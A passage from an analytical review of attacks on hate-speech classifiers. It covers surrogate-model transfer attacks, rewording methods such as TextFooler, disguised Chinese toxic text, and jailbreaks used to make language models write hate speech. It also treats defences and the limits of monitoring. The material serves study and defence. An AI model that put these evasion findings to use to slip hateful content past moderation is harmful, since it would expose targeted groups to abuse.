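On the reworded texts, the RoBERTa surrogate and Perspective agreed on the label only about 47 percent of the time. Agreement on ordinary texts does not reliably predict agreement on reworded ones, because most ordinary texts probably lie far from both boundaries. So two classifiers can give an openly hateful post quite different scores and still both label it hate. Reworded texts, however, tend to lie close to the surrogate's boundary, because attack programs often stop as soon as the label changes.

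Let $z_S(x')$ be the surrogate's value of $z$ for a reworded text, $z_T(x')$ the target's, and $e(x') = z_T(x') - z_S(x')$ the difference. If both use the same threshold, the rewording gets past the target only when

$$e(x') < z_\tau - z_S(x').$$

The right-hand side is how far the rewording cleared the surrogate's boundary. If it cleared the boundary by 2, the target's $z$ can be 1.9 higher than the surrogate's and the label will still be non-hate. If it cleared by only 0.1, a $z$ that is 0.2 higher is enough for the target to label it hate. If differences in either direction were equally likely, about half of the texts that barely crossed the surrogate's boundary would also cross the target's.

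Perspective's 0.471 is close to half, but the other rates go down to 0.208. The search could explain the lower rates. TextFooler picks replacements that lower the surrogate's score, so it tends to find words whose weight the surrogate underestimates, as the original toy classifier underestimates RARE. The target often gives the rewording a higher score than the surrogate did. Shen and colleagues don't report how far the texts were past the surrogate's boundary, so we can't tell from their results how much each effect contributed.

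*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a replication of HateBench's classifier tests, also found that small margins make results fragile. It compared ordinary language-model outputs with outputs produced after a prompt had bypassed the models' safeguards. Performance dropped most in classifiers that already operated close to the decision boundary.

Agreement on ordinary texts did predict which surrogates would work better. Among the six pairs in the table, none with higher agreement had a lower success rate on the target. But a small rise in agreement, from 93.3 to 95.5 percent, came with a large rise in success, from 0.208 to 0.496.

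### Overlap between training and test texts

Shen and colleagues emphasise that they trained the surrogates without the targets' training data. But the surrogates learned from the same pool of machine-written texts that supplied the test. They built a balanced set containing all 3,641 hateful texts in their collection and trained the surrogates on a random 80 percent of it. The 120 test texts come from the same 3,641, and the researchers mention no step to keep them out of the training data. Without such a step, one would expect about 96 of the 120 originals to be in it.

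The surrogate would have learned from the overlap how the target labeled the originals, but not how it labeled the rewordings. Still, a surrogate probably imitates its target better on texts similar to those it was trained on. In the sample log, surrogate and target agreed on 99 percent of the training texts and 93 percent of the others, so success rates on entirely new texts could be lower than those in the table.

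### Speed and the number of requests

Shen and colleagues claim that surrogates make the attack 13 to 21 times more efficient. That range comes from the average time per text with a RoBERTa surrogate, which fell from 37.9 to 2.8 seconds for Perspective and from 60.8 to 2.9 seconds for OpenAI's endpoint. For TweetHate, which ran locally, the average rose from 1.75 to 2.04 seconds.

The attack ran faster on the surrogate because its queries didn't go over the internet. A request to Perspective took about 0.115 seconds, and a query to the surrogate took about 0.008. The search didn't need fewer queries, averaging 354 on Perspective's surrogate and 329 on Perspective itself. With BERT surrogates, the speedups for the two hosted services were only about 7-fold and 12-fold. Hardware also affects the times. In the sample log, the direct attack on TweetHate took 1.14 seconds per text, compared with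 1.75 in the paper.

The time per text also doesn't account for the lower success rate. Per successful rewording, direct search took about 39 seconds for Perspective and 62 for OpenAI's endpoint, while the RoBERTa surrogates took about 6 and 10. By this measure, the surrogates were roughly six times as fast for both services, not counting the time needed to build them.

The figure of one request per text excludes the requests needed to build the surrogate. The target had to label each of the surrogate's roughly 5,800 training texts. With the roughly 119 texts in the Perspective test, the total is about 5,900 requests, compared with 39,000 for direct search, or about 106 per successful rewording instead of 340. This saving is far smaller than "one request" suggests, but it would grow if the same surrogate were used for more texts.

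### What defenders can notice

Shen and colleagues suggest monitoring requests in real time for the many near-identical texts that direct search produces. For attacks through a surrogate, they recommend focusing on when the attacker collects labels to train the surrogate, because the later requests are too few to stand out. They did not build or test such a monitor.

Total traffic is unlikely to reveal either kind of attack. Perspective was processing about 500 million requests a day by 2021, according to OODA Loop, and its engineers sometimes noticed sudden spikes. The 5,800 requests needed for the surrogate would be about 0.001 percent of one day's traffic. A monitor would have to examine the requests of individual accounts, and even there an unusual pattern may be innocent. Mendelsohn and colleagues' study of dog whistles sent Perspective thousands of similar hateful sentences, so a service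 that blocked every such pattern would also block research into its own failures.

Small-scale attempts are harder to notice, but they can still work. In HateBench, a surrogate trained on only 100 labelled texts produced rewordings that got past TweetHate 23 percent of the time. Monitoring doesn't help with openly published classifiers, because attackers can test them in private.

Keeping the model secret gives partial protection. In these tests, using a surrogate instead of the target's weights cut the attack's success rate by about half or more, but between a fifth and a half of the rewordings still got past the target. Retraining the model can move the boundary and make an existing surrogate less accurate, but it gives less protection against rewordings that exploit weaknesses the old and new models share.

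## Large language models as writers and as moderators

Large language models now write some of the hateful text that classifiers have to catch, and some systems also use them as classifiers. When a model writes text unlike the posts a classifier was trained on, the classifier may mislabel it even though nobody has reworded it. Using a language model as the classifier, by contrast, replaces the decision boundary.

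### Unmodified text from language models

Before testing any rewordings, Shen and colleagues measured how eight classifiers handled unedited text from language models. They asked six models for positive, neutral and negative remarks about each of 34 identity groups. They queried the models normally and under two *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. After labelling the output and removing refusals, they had 7,838 texts, 3,641 of them hateful. Jailbroken models wrote 91 percent of the hateful texts.

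The table gives F1 scores, averaged over the hate and non-hate labels, for text from two of the models and for human posts from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube.

| Classifier | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.878 | 0.621 | 0.679 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.905 | 0.658 | 0.632 |
| Detoxify (Original) | 0.782 | 0.598 | 0.595 |
| Detoxify (Unbiased) | 0.700 | 0.584 | 0.543 |
| LFTW | 0.844 | 0.710 | 0.660 |
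| TweetHate | 0.840 | 0.824 | 0.742 |
| HSBERT | 0.813 | 0.606 | 0.548 |
| BERT-HateXplain | 0.773 | 0.613 | 0.558 |

Perspective's fall from 0.878 to 0.621 looks like evidence that GPT-4's hate speech is harder to detect. But Perspective's accuracy on harmless texts also fell, from 0.815 for GPT-3.5 to 0.463 for GPT-4, and this turns out to explain the whole drop. The averaged F1 is

$$F_1 = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2\,TP}{TP+FP+N_h}+\frac{2\,TN}{TN+FN+N_n}\right),$$

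where $N_h$ and $N_n$ are the numbers of hateful and harmless texts, $TP$ and $FN$ the hateful texts caught and missed, and $TN$ and $FP$ the harmless texts passed and wrongly flagged. GPT-4 wrote 321 hateful and 726 harmless texts, so an accuracy of 0.463 means that Perspective wrongly flagged about 390 harmless ones. With that many false positives, an F1 of 0.621 is possible only if Perspective caught about 315 of the 321 hateful texts, or 98 percent. The same calculation for GPT-3.5 gives 94 percent. Perspective therefore missed a smaller share of GPT-4's hate speech than of GPT-3.5's.

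Shen and colleagues found profanity in 53 percent of GPT-4's harmless texts, compared with 17 percent of GPT-3.5's. The jailbreaks may be partly responsible, since they can make a model swear even when it says nothing hateful. Classifiers also mistake offensive human posts for hate speech. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), an average of 38 percent of the tweets in the top 0.5 percent by hate score were offensive but did not target a protected group.

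Shen and colleagues also point to GPT-4's less predictable wording and richer vocabulary. Distinct words made up 12.3 percent of all words in its texts, compared with 10.0 percent for GPT-3.5. The vocabulary comparison is weak because this percentage falls as a collection grows, and GPT-4's texts were fewer and shorter.

Text from a newer model is not necessarily harder to classify than human text. Seven of the eight classifiers scored higher on GPT-4's texts than on the human posts, and TweetHate did almost as well on GPT-4 as on GPT-3.5. When Shen and colleagues tried more elaborate requests, some of the resulting hate speech got past weaker classifiers such as Detoxify, but OpenAI's endpoint and TweetHate could still detect it.

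### The same test with newer writers

Becker, Jongen and colleagues repeated these experiments in *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs*, published in September 2026. They used the same six language models and added GPT-5-nano, GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They also added a ninth classifier, omni-moderation, the successor to the OpenAI moderation model in the original study. The table shows how many of each language model's 1,836 outputs counted as hateful.

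| Language model | HateBench | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1,079 | 455 |
| GPT-4 | 321 | 0 |
| Vicuna | 703 | 874 |
| Baichuan2 | 677 | 873 |
| Dolly2 | 551 | 857 |
| OPT | 310 | 742 |
| GPT-5-nano | not tested | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | not tested | 0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | not tested | 1,253 |

Neither of the old jailbreaks still worked on GPT-4, and only one worked on GPT-3.5. The test covered just these two prompts, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's models can no longer write hate speech. Anyone who wants machine-written hate speech can also download a more compliant model, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct, which produced more of it than any other model in either study.

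Four of the older models are also downloadable, and Becker and colleagues used the same versions as Shen and colleagues, yet hateful outputs rose by 24 percent for Vicuna, 139 percent for OPT, and amounts in between for the other two. Part of the rise is probably due to a change in labelling, because Becker and colleagues used GPT-5-mini instead of people to label the new texts. On HateBench's original texts, GPT-5-mini agreed with the human labels 86.4 percent of the time, but it labelled 748 harmless texts as hate and only 270 hateful texts as non-hate. It disagreed with human judges on 36 of a sample of 100 new texts from OPT.

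The replication can't show how well classifiers detect hate speech from OpenAI's newer models, because those models produced none. Its appendix describes rewording tests on hate speech from all three added models, but by the paper's own count, only Mistral-7B-Instruct could have supplied any.

OpenAI's newer classifier, omni-moderation, was no better than its predecessor on the original texts, which people had labelled. Becker and colleagues set each classifier's threshold to maximise its F1, and both OpenAI models scored 0.838, just below TweetHate's 0.844. On the GPT-4 texts alone, omni-moderation scored 0.658 and its predecessor 0.673. On the newly generated texts, omni-moderation scored highest, at 0.891, compared with 0.835 for Perspective. Becker and colleagues caution that an OpenAI model had also supplied the labels for these texts, which probably favoured an OpenAI classifier.

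### Old rewording methods against a newer classifier

Becker and colleagues reran HateBench's five rewording methods on the same 120 hateful texts. The methods worked as well as before on Perspective and TweetHate, and TextFooler's success rates matched the original results to three decimal places (0.966 and 0.975). When the researchers attacked OpenAI's omni-moderation, they also used two more samples of 120 texts, one from HateBench's collection and one from their own.

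| Method | Older OpenAI model, original 120 | omni-moderation, original 120 | omni-moderation, new HateBench sample | omni-moderation, newly generated texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 0.728 | 0.711 | 0.667 | 0.761 |
| TextBugger | 0.833 | 0.772 | 0.783 | 0.805 |
| PWWS | 0.903 | 0.860 | 0.850 | 0.876 |
| TextFooler | 0.974 | 0.991 | 0.917 | 0.965 |
| TextFooler, identity terms fixed | 0.955 | 0.825 | 0.833 | 0.876 |
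| Paraphrase | 0.939 | 0.920 | 0.915 | 0.920 |

The paper reports an improvement in robustness of about 0.05. This figure is the average size of the changes on the original 120 texts, and it includes TextFooler's rise from 0.974 to 0.991 as if it were a fall. The average fall was 0.042, and about half of it came from the version of TextFooler that does not change identity terms. That version matters most in practice because its rewordings are the most likely to stay hateful.

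For each combination of method and classifier, Becker and colleagues checked by hand whether 10 rewordings were still hateful towards the same group. Against omni-moderation, all 10 from the restricted TextFooler were still hateful, as were 7 of the 10 from the ordinary version. Multiplying these shares by the success rates gives about 83 real evasions per 100 texts the classifier had originally caught for the restricted version, and 69 for the ordinary one. HateBench's figures for the older OpenAI model were 92 and 90. Ten texts are too few for a precise comparison, but rewording clearly still worked against the newer classifier.

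The tests used the version of omni-moderation dated 26 September 2024, two years before the replication appeared, so the results don't cover any later version.

Becker and colleagues also explain why HateBench's success rates for OpenAI's classifier fit a total of 114 texts instead of 120. Shen and colleagues selected the texts with a threshold of 0.055 for that classifier but ran the attacks with a threshold of 0.37. At the higher threshold, the classifier already labelled six of the unedited texts non-hate.

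They suspect that this mismatch inflated HateBench's results more widely, because success rates against Perspective and TweetHate were about 6 points lower on the new HateBench sample. Six texts can't explain that drop. Even if all six had been successes against Perspective, removing them would lower TextFooler's rate only from 0.966 to 0.965, whereas the rate on the new sample was 0.883. The original sample's composition is a more plausible cause, since jailbroken models wrote 83 percent of its texts but 95 percent of the texts from which Shen and colleagues should have drawn it.

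Ordinary rate limits slowed the attacks more than the newer classifier did. TextFooler needed 321 seconds per text with free access to Perspective, which was limited to one request per second, compared with 38 seconds in HateBench. Such a limit slows a large campaign but does little to stop someone rewording a single post.

### How a model applies a written policy

Policy-guided models, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, judge each post against written rules. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, describe the task as choosing an answer $y$ for a post $x$ and a list of rules $R = \{r_1, \dots, r_m\}$. The answer is 0 if the post breaks no rule and $j$ if it breaks rule $r_j$. If the model gives a probability for each answer, the probability of any violation is

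$$P(y \neq 0 \mid x, R) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} P(y=j \mid x, R).$$

The decision boundary therefore depends on $R$ and on how the system turns the probabilities into a label. Suppose a vague rewording gets a probability of 0.4 for "no rule broken" and 0.2 for each of three rules. A system that picks the most probable answer lets the post through, but one that adds the three violation probabilities gets 0.6 and flags the post at a threshold of 0.5. The risk of missing a violation by picking the most probable answer grows with the number of overlapping rules, and the test set that Mazzoni and Failla used for Facebook's hate speech policy has 41 policy labels.

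In October 2026, Mazzoni and Failla tested two "System One Models", Jev and Laya, on that set and four others. These models read rules in ordinary language, as a chatbot does, but return only a choice or a number. Each model was tested with the rules alone and with the five most similar past decisions added. The past decisions generally helped Jev choose the right rule. With Laya, they often changed how many posts it flagged without making it better at telling violations from harmless posts. Jev matched or exceeded specialised systems in several of the tests. However, the results don't measure evasion, because none of the five sets pairs a caught text with a reworded version.

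A language model's main advantage against rewording is that it doesn't need a labelled example of every hostile word. The toy classifier gives RARE almost no weight, but a large language model has probably seen the word in ordinary writing and can connect it with INSULT. It may also have seen common misspellings and abbreviations, and can work out new ones from the rest of the sentence.

A model can also restate a disguised post in plain words before judging it. In *ContiGuard* (2026), a language model suggests what the disguised text may originally have meant and lists clues to its toxicity. The system adds these notes to the text before a toxicity detector classifies it.

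Recovering disguised words isn't enough to detect hostility that lies in an unstated conclusion. In SoftHateBench, even general language models missed many such texts. Rules can also lead a model to misjudge a word that is abusive from one speaker and friendly from another, as with reclaimed slurs, the subject of *Policy Over Purpose* (2026).

### Disguised toxicity in Chinese

Writers can disguise Chinese words in ways that English doesn't allow. They can replace a character with one that sounds the same, split it into its parts, or write only the first Latin letter of its pronunciation. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, applied eight kinds of disguise to the toxic terms in 2,533 sentences. Four native speakers rated the readability of the disguised sentences from 1 to 5, and the researchers dropped those that scored below 3.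 The remaining 20,087 averaged 3.94.

Nine language models then judged the texts using written instructions that defined toxic content. The sentences included offensive language as well as hate speech, so the results are not specific to hate speech. The table gives the percentage of toxic texts each model detected, with instructions in Chinese except in the last column.

| Model | Undisguised | Average of eight disguises | Sound-alike characters | Traditional characters | Average, English instructions |
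|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 91.8 | 70.1 | 48.6 | 92.1 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 72.6 | 49.0 | 93.7 | 44.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.5 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 94.2 | 54.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 72.5 | 60.0 | 45.9 | 81.3 | 41.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.1 | 59.5 | 39.0 | 82.4 | 44.4 |
| GLM-4-Air | 89.5 | 73.7 | 53.2 | 93.1 | 73.3 |
| Qwen-turbo | 90.6 | 85.6 | 68.1 | 94.9 | 69.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.9 | 70.3 | 53.5 | 84.7 | 59.9 |
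| Yi-1.5-9B | 90.6 | 78.9 | 60.7 | 91.1 | 72.3 |

On average, the nine models detected 86 percent of the undisguised texts and 71 percent of the disguised ones. Sound-alike characters caused the most misses. Yang and colleagues write that detection of texts disguised this way stayed below 60 percent, but Qwen-turbo and Yi-1.5-9B exceeded that figure.

Switching from simplified to traditional Chinese characters raised hate speech detection for seven of the nine models, although it doesn't change a sentence's meaning. Some models may treat an unusual mixture of characters as a sign of hate speech in itself, which could also lead them to flag harmless posts.

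The language of the instructions also mattered, especially for disguised texts. When Yang and colleagues switched from Chinese to English instructions, GPT-4o's detection of undisguised texts fell by 4 points, while its average on disguised texts fell by 28. A disguise that fails on one site could therefore work on another that uses the same model with different instructions.

Yang and colleagues found that adding ten examples to GPT-4o-mini's instructions raised its detection of words reduced to their initials from 50.5 to 92.5 percent, while false alarms on harmless texts rose only from 2.7 to 4.0 percent. Fine-tuning the model on ten examples raised detection to 98.6 percent, but false alarms rose to 30.6 percent. In 10,000 posts of which 100 are toxic and disguised this way, the original model would catch 51 of the toxic posts and wrongly flag about 270 harmless ones, while the fine-tuned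 model would catch 99 and wrongly flag about 3,000.

In a small human check, the fine-tuned model misread 63 percent of the texts with initials. It had mostly learned to flag more texts rather than to decode the disguised ones. The exact false alarm rates may be unreliable, because the paper also reports an F1 of about 0.6 for GPT-4o-mini before any of these changes. A false alarm rate of 2.7 percent should have produced an F1 of about 0.9 on undisguised texts and 0.8 on disguised ones.

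More recent models still have trouble with disguised Chinese. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang et al., September 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The disguises were all visual: a writer splits a character into its parts or replaces the parts with similar-looking symbols from other scripts. Two people shown the altered characters without context identified the originals 99 percent of the time.

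Across 176,916 comparisons between an original text and its disguised version, disguising the text raised the false negative rate by 6.1 percentage points and the false positive rate by 4.7. The label "harmful" covers insults to individuals as well as attacks on identity groups. Disguising the words that determined the label had a larger effect than disguising the words around them, and disguising both had the largest. The overall effect is smaller than in the 2025 study, but this isn't evidence of progress, because Wang and colleagues left out sound-alike characters and included versions in which the words that determined the label stayed intact.

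The models kept only 75.7 percent of their correct decisions on the original texts, but their overall accuracy fell by just 5 points, so many other decisions must have changed from wrong to right. A model that was right on 60 percent of the originals, for example, would have lost almost 15 points and regained almost 10. Some of the labels are also debatable, since the annotators' agreement was low (kappa of 0.333) before they resolved their disagreements.

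Wang and colleagues asked each model to transcribe the text, infer the writer's intended message, and classify the text as harmful or harmless. They found errors at all three stages. A model may misread the characters, read them correctly but fail to recover the phrase, or recover the phrase and still classify it as harmless. Restoring the original spelling would help with the first two errors but not the third.

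Disguised wording also causes errors outside moderation. In *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, Wan, Li and Huang (2026) asked five models to find coded language in Chinese reviews of restaurants and other businesses. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.2, had an F1 of 0.78.

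## Defences and what they cost

Operators can undo disguises before scoring a text, train the classifier on disguised examples, score several versions of each text, repair the classifier, lower the threshold for flagging, or send doubtful posts to human reviewers. Each defence stops some evasions, but most also raise costs or cause more harmless posts to be flagged.

### Undoing the edits

Text *normalisation* converts different forms of a character or word into one standard form. A program might turn look-alike characters and digits back into ordinary letters, delete invisible characters, then run a spell-checker that replaces each unknown word with the closest one in its dictionary. If this corrects a misspelt INSULT, the toy classifier gives "GROUP are INSULT" its original score of 0.88.

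Gröndahl and colleagues ran a standard spell-checker on hateful texts in which their program had swapped letters. For the word network trained on racist and sexist tweets, F1 rose from 0.27 to 0.68, not far below the 0.76 for unedited text. For the same network trained on tweets about refugees and Muslims, F1 rose only from 0.23 to 0.43, well below the 0.69 for unedited text.

Normalisation works best when it makes the original and edited texts identical. Gröndahl and colleagues did this for their two character-count models by deleting every space from the training and test texts, so adding or removing spaces had no effect. These models had F1 scores of 0.74 and 0.72, compared with 0.75 for the ordinary models on unedited text. Word-based models can't use this method because they need the spaces.

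Normalisation can also introduce errors. A program that turns every 0 into an O will garble prices and dates. A spell-checker may replace a correctly spelt but rare slur with a common harmless word, which removes the evidence of hate.

A spell-checker also does nothing against added friendly words or paraphrasing. Chai and colleagues note that programs designed to detect abnormal text can catch some words swapped for rare synonyms, but a writer can avoid detection by choosing common ones.

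### Training on edited texts

In *adversarial training*, developers add reworded texts to the training data with their correct labels. If they trained the toy classifier on many hateful texts padded with FRIENDLY, the word would become weaker evidence against hate, and its weight might shrink from −1.2 to −0.3. The score for "GROUP are INSULT FRIENDLY FRIENDLY" would then rise from 0.40 to 0.80, with a $z$ of 1.4.

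Gröndahl and colleagues retrained all seven of their classifiers against each kind of edit. For changes to letters and spaces, they doubled the training set by adding an edited copy of each text. The table shows F1 for the hate label on edited texts, before and after retraining.

| Classifier | Unedited | Digits for letters | Common words added | Letters swapped | Spaces removed | Spaces added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
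| Character counts, logistic | 0.75 | 0.61 → 0.74 | 0.48 → 0.68 | 0.60 → 0.71 | 0.54 → 0.75 | 0.75 → 0.71 |
| Character counts, neural | 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.73 | 0.50 → 0.72 | 0.55 → 0.71 | 0.56 → 0.76 | 0.75 → 0.71 |
| Word network, Davidson tweets | 0.43 | 0.00 → 0.33 | 0.04 → 0.38 | 0.31 → 0.35 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.04 → 0.34 |
| Word network, racist and sexist tweets | 0.76 | 0.09 → 0.77 | 0.64 → 0.75 | 0.27 → 0.67 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.43 → 0.66 |
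| Word network, tweets on refugees and Muslims | 0.69 | 0.03 → 0.76 | 0.18 → 0.70 | 0.23 → 0.61 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.08 → 0.63 |
| Word LSTM, racist and sexist tweets | 0.70 | 0.19 → 0.71 | 0.27 → 0.68 | 0.40 → 0.66 | 0.00 → 0.02 | 0.42 → 0.64 |
| Word counts, three labels | 0.50 | 0.04 → 0.48 | 0.48 → 0.44 | 0.30 → 0.42 | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.18 → 0.44 |

Retraining worked best against digit substitutions, because the program always replaced a given letter with the same digit. If the training set contained a word, its edited copy had the same altered spelling that would appear in the test. Swapped letters and added spaces are less predictable. A single added space can go in any of $n-1$ places in a word of $n$ letters, so the training copies cover only some of the possible versions.

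Retraining barely helped the word-based models when the program removed all the spaces, because each post had become one long word that the models could recognise only if the same post appeared again. The character-count models recovered completely.

The three-label model got worse at handling added words. Its F1 fell from 0.48 to 0.44 when the added words were common ones and from 0.45 to 0.30 when they were typical of non-hateful texts. Gröndahl and colleagues think the cause was its unbalanced training data, which consisted mostly of offensive but non-hateful tweets.

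These tests favour the defence, since the same program produced the edits for training and testing. Gröndahl and colleagues also don't report how the retrained models did on unedited texts, so retraining may have made the models worse at classifying them. Someone who tries a different kind of edit, or searches for a version the classifier misses, is harder to stop. When Chai and colleagues tested a BERT rumour detector against four attack programs, adversarial training lowered the attack success rate by only 4 to 12 percentage points.

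### Scoring several versions of the same text

Chai and colleagues' own defence does not need to know what kind of edit someone has made. When a text arrives, a language model writes $N$ new versions with the same meaning. Each of $M$ classifiers then scores the submitted text and all the new versions. In the simplest form of the system, the final score is the average,

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left(\frac{1}{N+1}\sum_{i=0}^{N} s_{ij}\right),$$

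where $s_{ij}$ is the score that classifier $j$ gives to version $i$, and version 0 is the submitted text. The system labels the text harmful if the average is above the threshold.

Suppose someone submits "GROUP are RARE", which the toy classifier scores at 0.475. The language model writes three versions, two that use INSULT and one that keeps RARE. The four scores average 0.68, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the system labels the text hate. Chai and colleagues used the openly available LLaMA to write the versions because many advanced models limit how they respond to potentially harmful content.

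The method assumes that a successful rewording keeps the meaning of the original text, so new versions of the rewording will keep it too. It also assumes that the classifier should catch most of these new versions, because it caught the original and generally does well on varied texts.

From these assumptions, Chai and colleagues derive a lower bound on the chance of a correct label. With one classifier, let the scores of texts with the same meaning have mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, and let $\delta = |\mu - \tau|$ be the distance from the mean to the threshold. Then

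$$P(\text{correct}) \ge 1 - \frac{v}{(N+1)\,\delta^2}.$$

If $\mu = 0.6$, $\tau = 0.5$ and $v = 0.04$, the chance of a correct label is at least $1 - 4/(N+1)$. This minimum is zero with three new versions, 60 percent with nine and 90 percent with 39.

The bound relies on the scores varying independently, which is doubtful when one language model writes every version from the same text. If the scores have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, the variance of their average is

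$$v\,\frac{1+N\rho}{N+1},$$

which approaches $\rho v$ as $N$ grows. With a correlation of 0.5, the variance in the example never falls below 0.02, and the bound guarantees nothing however many versions the model writes. The same problem arises with several classifiers if they tend to make the same mistakes.

The full system replaces the plain average with a weighted one. It first gives less weight to versions on which the classifiers disagree, and to classifiers whose scores vary a lot between versions. A small neural network then adjusts the weights. Developers train this network and the classifiers in turn, on separate sets of ordinary and reworded texts.

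### Results and running cost

Chai and colleagues tested the system on hate speech, extremist posts and rumours. They report better robustness overall, but the main paper gives detailed results only for rumours. Their hate speech dataset, ETHOS, has 998 comments, 100 of them for testing, so a few texts could change a comparison between defences. The table shows attack success rates on rumours, in percent, for the simpler averaging method and some alternatives.

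| Defence | Misspellings | Synonyms | Rephrasing | Mixed edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT without a defence | 56.9 | 58.3 | 43.6 | 75.0 |
| Adversarial training | 50.6 | 48.7 | 39.7 | 63.4 |
| Detecting and restoring edited words | 31.8 | 30.2 | 33.5 | 41.2 |
| Language model cleans up the text | 19.4 | 21.0 | 19.8 | 34.5 |
| Several versions, one classifier | 16.0 | 16.4 | 23.3 | 31.9 |
| Several versions, five classifiers | 12.1 | 15.2 | 15.0 | 19.7 |

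Much of the benefit seems to come simply from having a language model rewrite the text. Cleaning up the text this way lowered the worst attack success rate from 75.0 to 34.5 percent. Averaging several versions with one classifier lowered it only slightly more, to 31.9 percent, and did worse than cleanup against rephrasing. Adding four more classifiers made a larger difference, lowering the worst rate to 19.7 percent.

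Mixed edits that were not in the training data evaded the full system 13.2 percent of the time. With only one classifier, the evasion rate rose to between 23 and 32 percent, depending on the classifier. Replacing the full system's elaborate weights with fixed ones raised the rate only to 14.8 percent, so using several classifiers mattered far more than how the system weighted them. The best competing defence, which Chai and colleagues had strengthened with similar components, let through 15.1 percent.

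These rates count changed labels, so they include rewordings that lost the original meaning. Chai and colleagues describe testing the full system with one set of reworded texts per scenario, shared by all the defences. They assume that attackers know the details of the detector, but an attacker who searched against the finished system might find rewordings missing from the shared set.

Generating ten new versions of each post and running five classifiers would require 55 scores per post instead of one. Chai and colleagues consider their system efficient enough for real-world use, but at Perspective's volume of about 500 million requests a day, those settings would require 5 billion generated texts and 27.5 billion scores daily. A platform could save money by checking only posts that score near the threshold, but it would then miss well-disguised posts that score low. It could also leave its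 existing classifiers unchanged and train only the weights, which Chai and colleagues found cheaper but less effective.

### When every classifier misses the meaning

Averaging doesn't help if the classifiers don't detect what the text implies. The toy classifier scores the insinuation "GROUP moved in last spring, and HARM began in the summer" at 0.45. Faithful new versions would place the same two facts side by side without stating the accusation. If they all score about 0.45, their average will too, and the label will stay non-hate at a threshold of 0.5.

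Using more versions can make this error more certain. In the formula, $\delta$ is only a distance, so it is the same whether the mean is above or below the threshold. If hateful texts with a given meaning have a mean score of 0.4 instead of 0.6, the same calculation with 39 new versions gives at least a 90 percent chance of the wrong label. Chai and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the classifier does better than random guessing. That assumption may be true of a classifier's results overall but false for soft hate speech, where many of the systems tested in SoftHateBench missed most of the texts.

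Instructing a language model to spell out the accusation in its new versions would make the classifiers more likely to catch it. But those versions would no longer be faithful to the text. The same instruction could also add an accusation the author never made to a harmless remark about when GROUP moved in.

### Switching off part of the classifier

Furniturewala and Zubiaga tried to repair classifiers by changing their internals. They trained BERT and RoBERTa separately on Jigsaw, a collection of comments written by people, and ToxiGen, a collection of statements about 13 minority groups written by GPT-3. This produced four classifiers, each with 144 attention heads.

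The attack had white-box access to the classifiers. It used gradients to shift the numbers representing each word in the direction that raised the classifier's error, then substituted the real word whose numbers were closest. The classifiers correctly labelled no more than 0.21 percent of the resulting texts.

That near-zero accuracy covers only the texts on which the attack succeeded. Out of 7,400 texts, the attack fooled RoBERTa on 33 percent of those from Jigsaw and 61 percent of those from ToxiGen, and BERT on 68 and 69 percent. If these figures count only texts that the classifier had originally labelled correctly, RoBERTa was still about 62 percent accurate on all the Jigsaw texts after the attack.

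Furniturewala and Zubiaga set the output of one head at a time to zero and measured the error on the reworded texts. If the error fell, the head had contributed to the failure, and they could leave it switched off without retraining the model. Switching off one head raised accuracy on the reworded Jigsaw texts by 70.4 percentage points for RoBERTa and 50.5 for BERT. On ToxiGen, each model gained about 24 points. Heads chosen using half of the reworded texts worked almost as well on the other half.

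The Jigsaw results are much weaker evidence of protection against evasion than they appear, because the attack also pushed harmless texts towards the toxic label. Only 583 of the 7,400 Jigsaw texts were originally toxic, so at least 76 percent of the texts that fooled RoBERTa, and at least 88 percent of those that fooled BERT, were harmless comments misclassified as toxic.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga also switched off two heads and measured the effect on test sets with different shares of toxic texts. Extrapolating to sets with only toxic or only harmless texts gives separate estimates for toxic and harmless texts, which the table shows in percentage points.

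| Classifier | Recovery of reworded toxic texts | Recovery of reworded harmless texts | Change in accuracy on ordinary toxic texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 0 | +74 | −21 |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 0 | +97 | −41 |
| BERT, ToxiGen | +14 | +34 | −2 |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | +40 | +26 | +1 |

On Jigsaw, the repair recovered almost none of the toxic texts that had evaded the classifiers, and it made both classifiers miss many more ordinary toxic comments. Furniturewala and Zubiaga describe the switched-off heads as "selective toxic-class detectors", which fits this pattern. A classifier that is worse at detecting toxicity will correctly stop flagging harmless texts, whether or not it resists rewording. The reported accuracy loss of at most 0.6 points understates the damage because only 8 percent of the comments in that test were toxic.

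ToxiGen is closer to hate speech because its statements concern minority groups. The repair did help against evasion on this dataset. RoBERTa recovered about 40 percent of the reworded toxic texts and performed only slightly worse on ordinary ones.

Two forms of retraining serve as a comparison. One makes small, gradient-based changes to the numbers inside the model during training. The other, *data augmentation*, adds one reworded text to the training data for every three ordinary texts. The table gives accuracy on reworded texts, with accuracy on ordinary texts in brackets.

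| Classifier | No repair | Two heads off | Adversarial training inside the model | Data augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 0.0 (94.9) | 66.0 (94.7) | 42.7 (95.0) | 65.8 (88.7) |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 0.0 (94.5) | 73.1 (93.9) | 69.0 (94.9) | 59.1 (83.6) |
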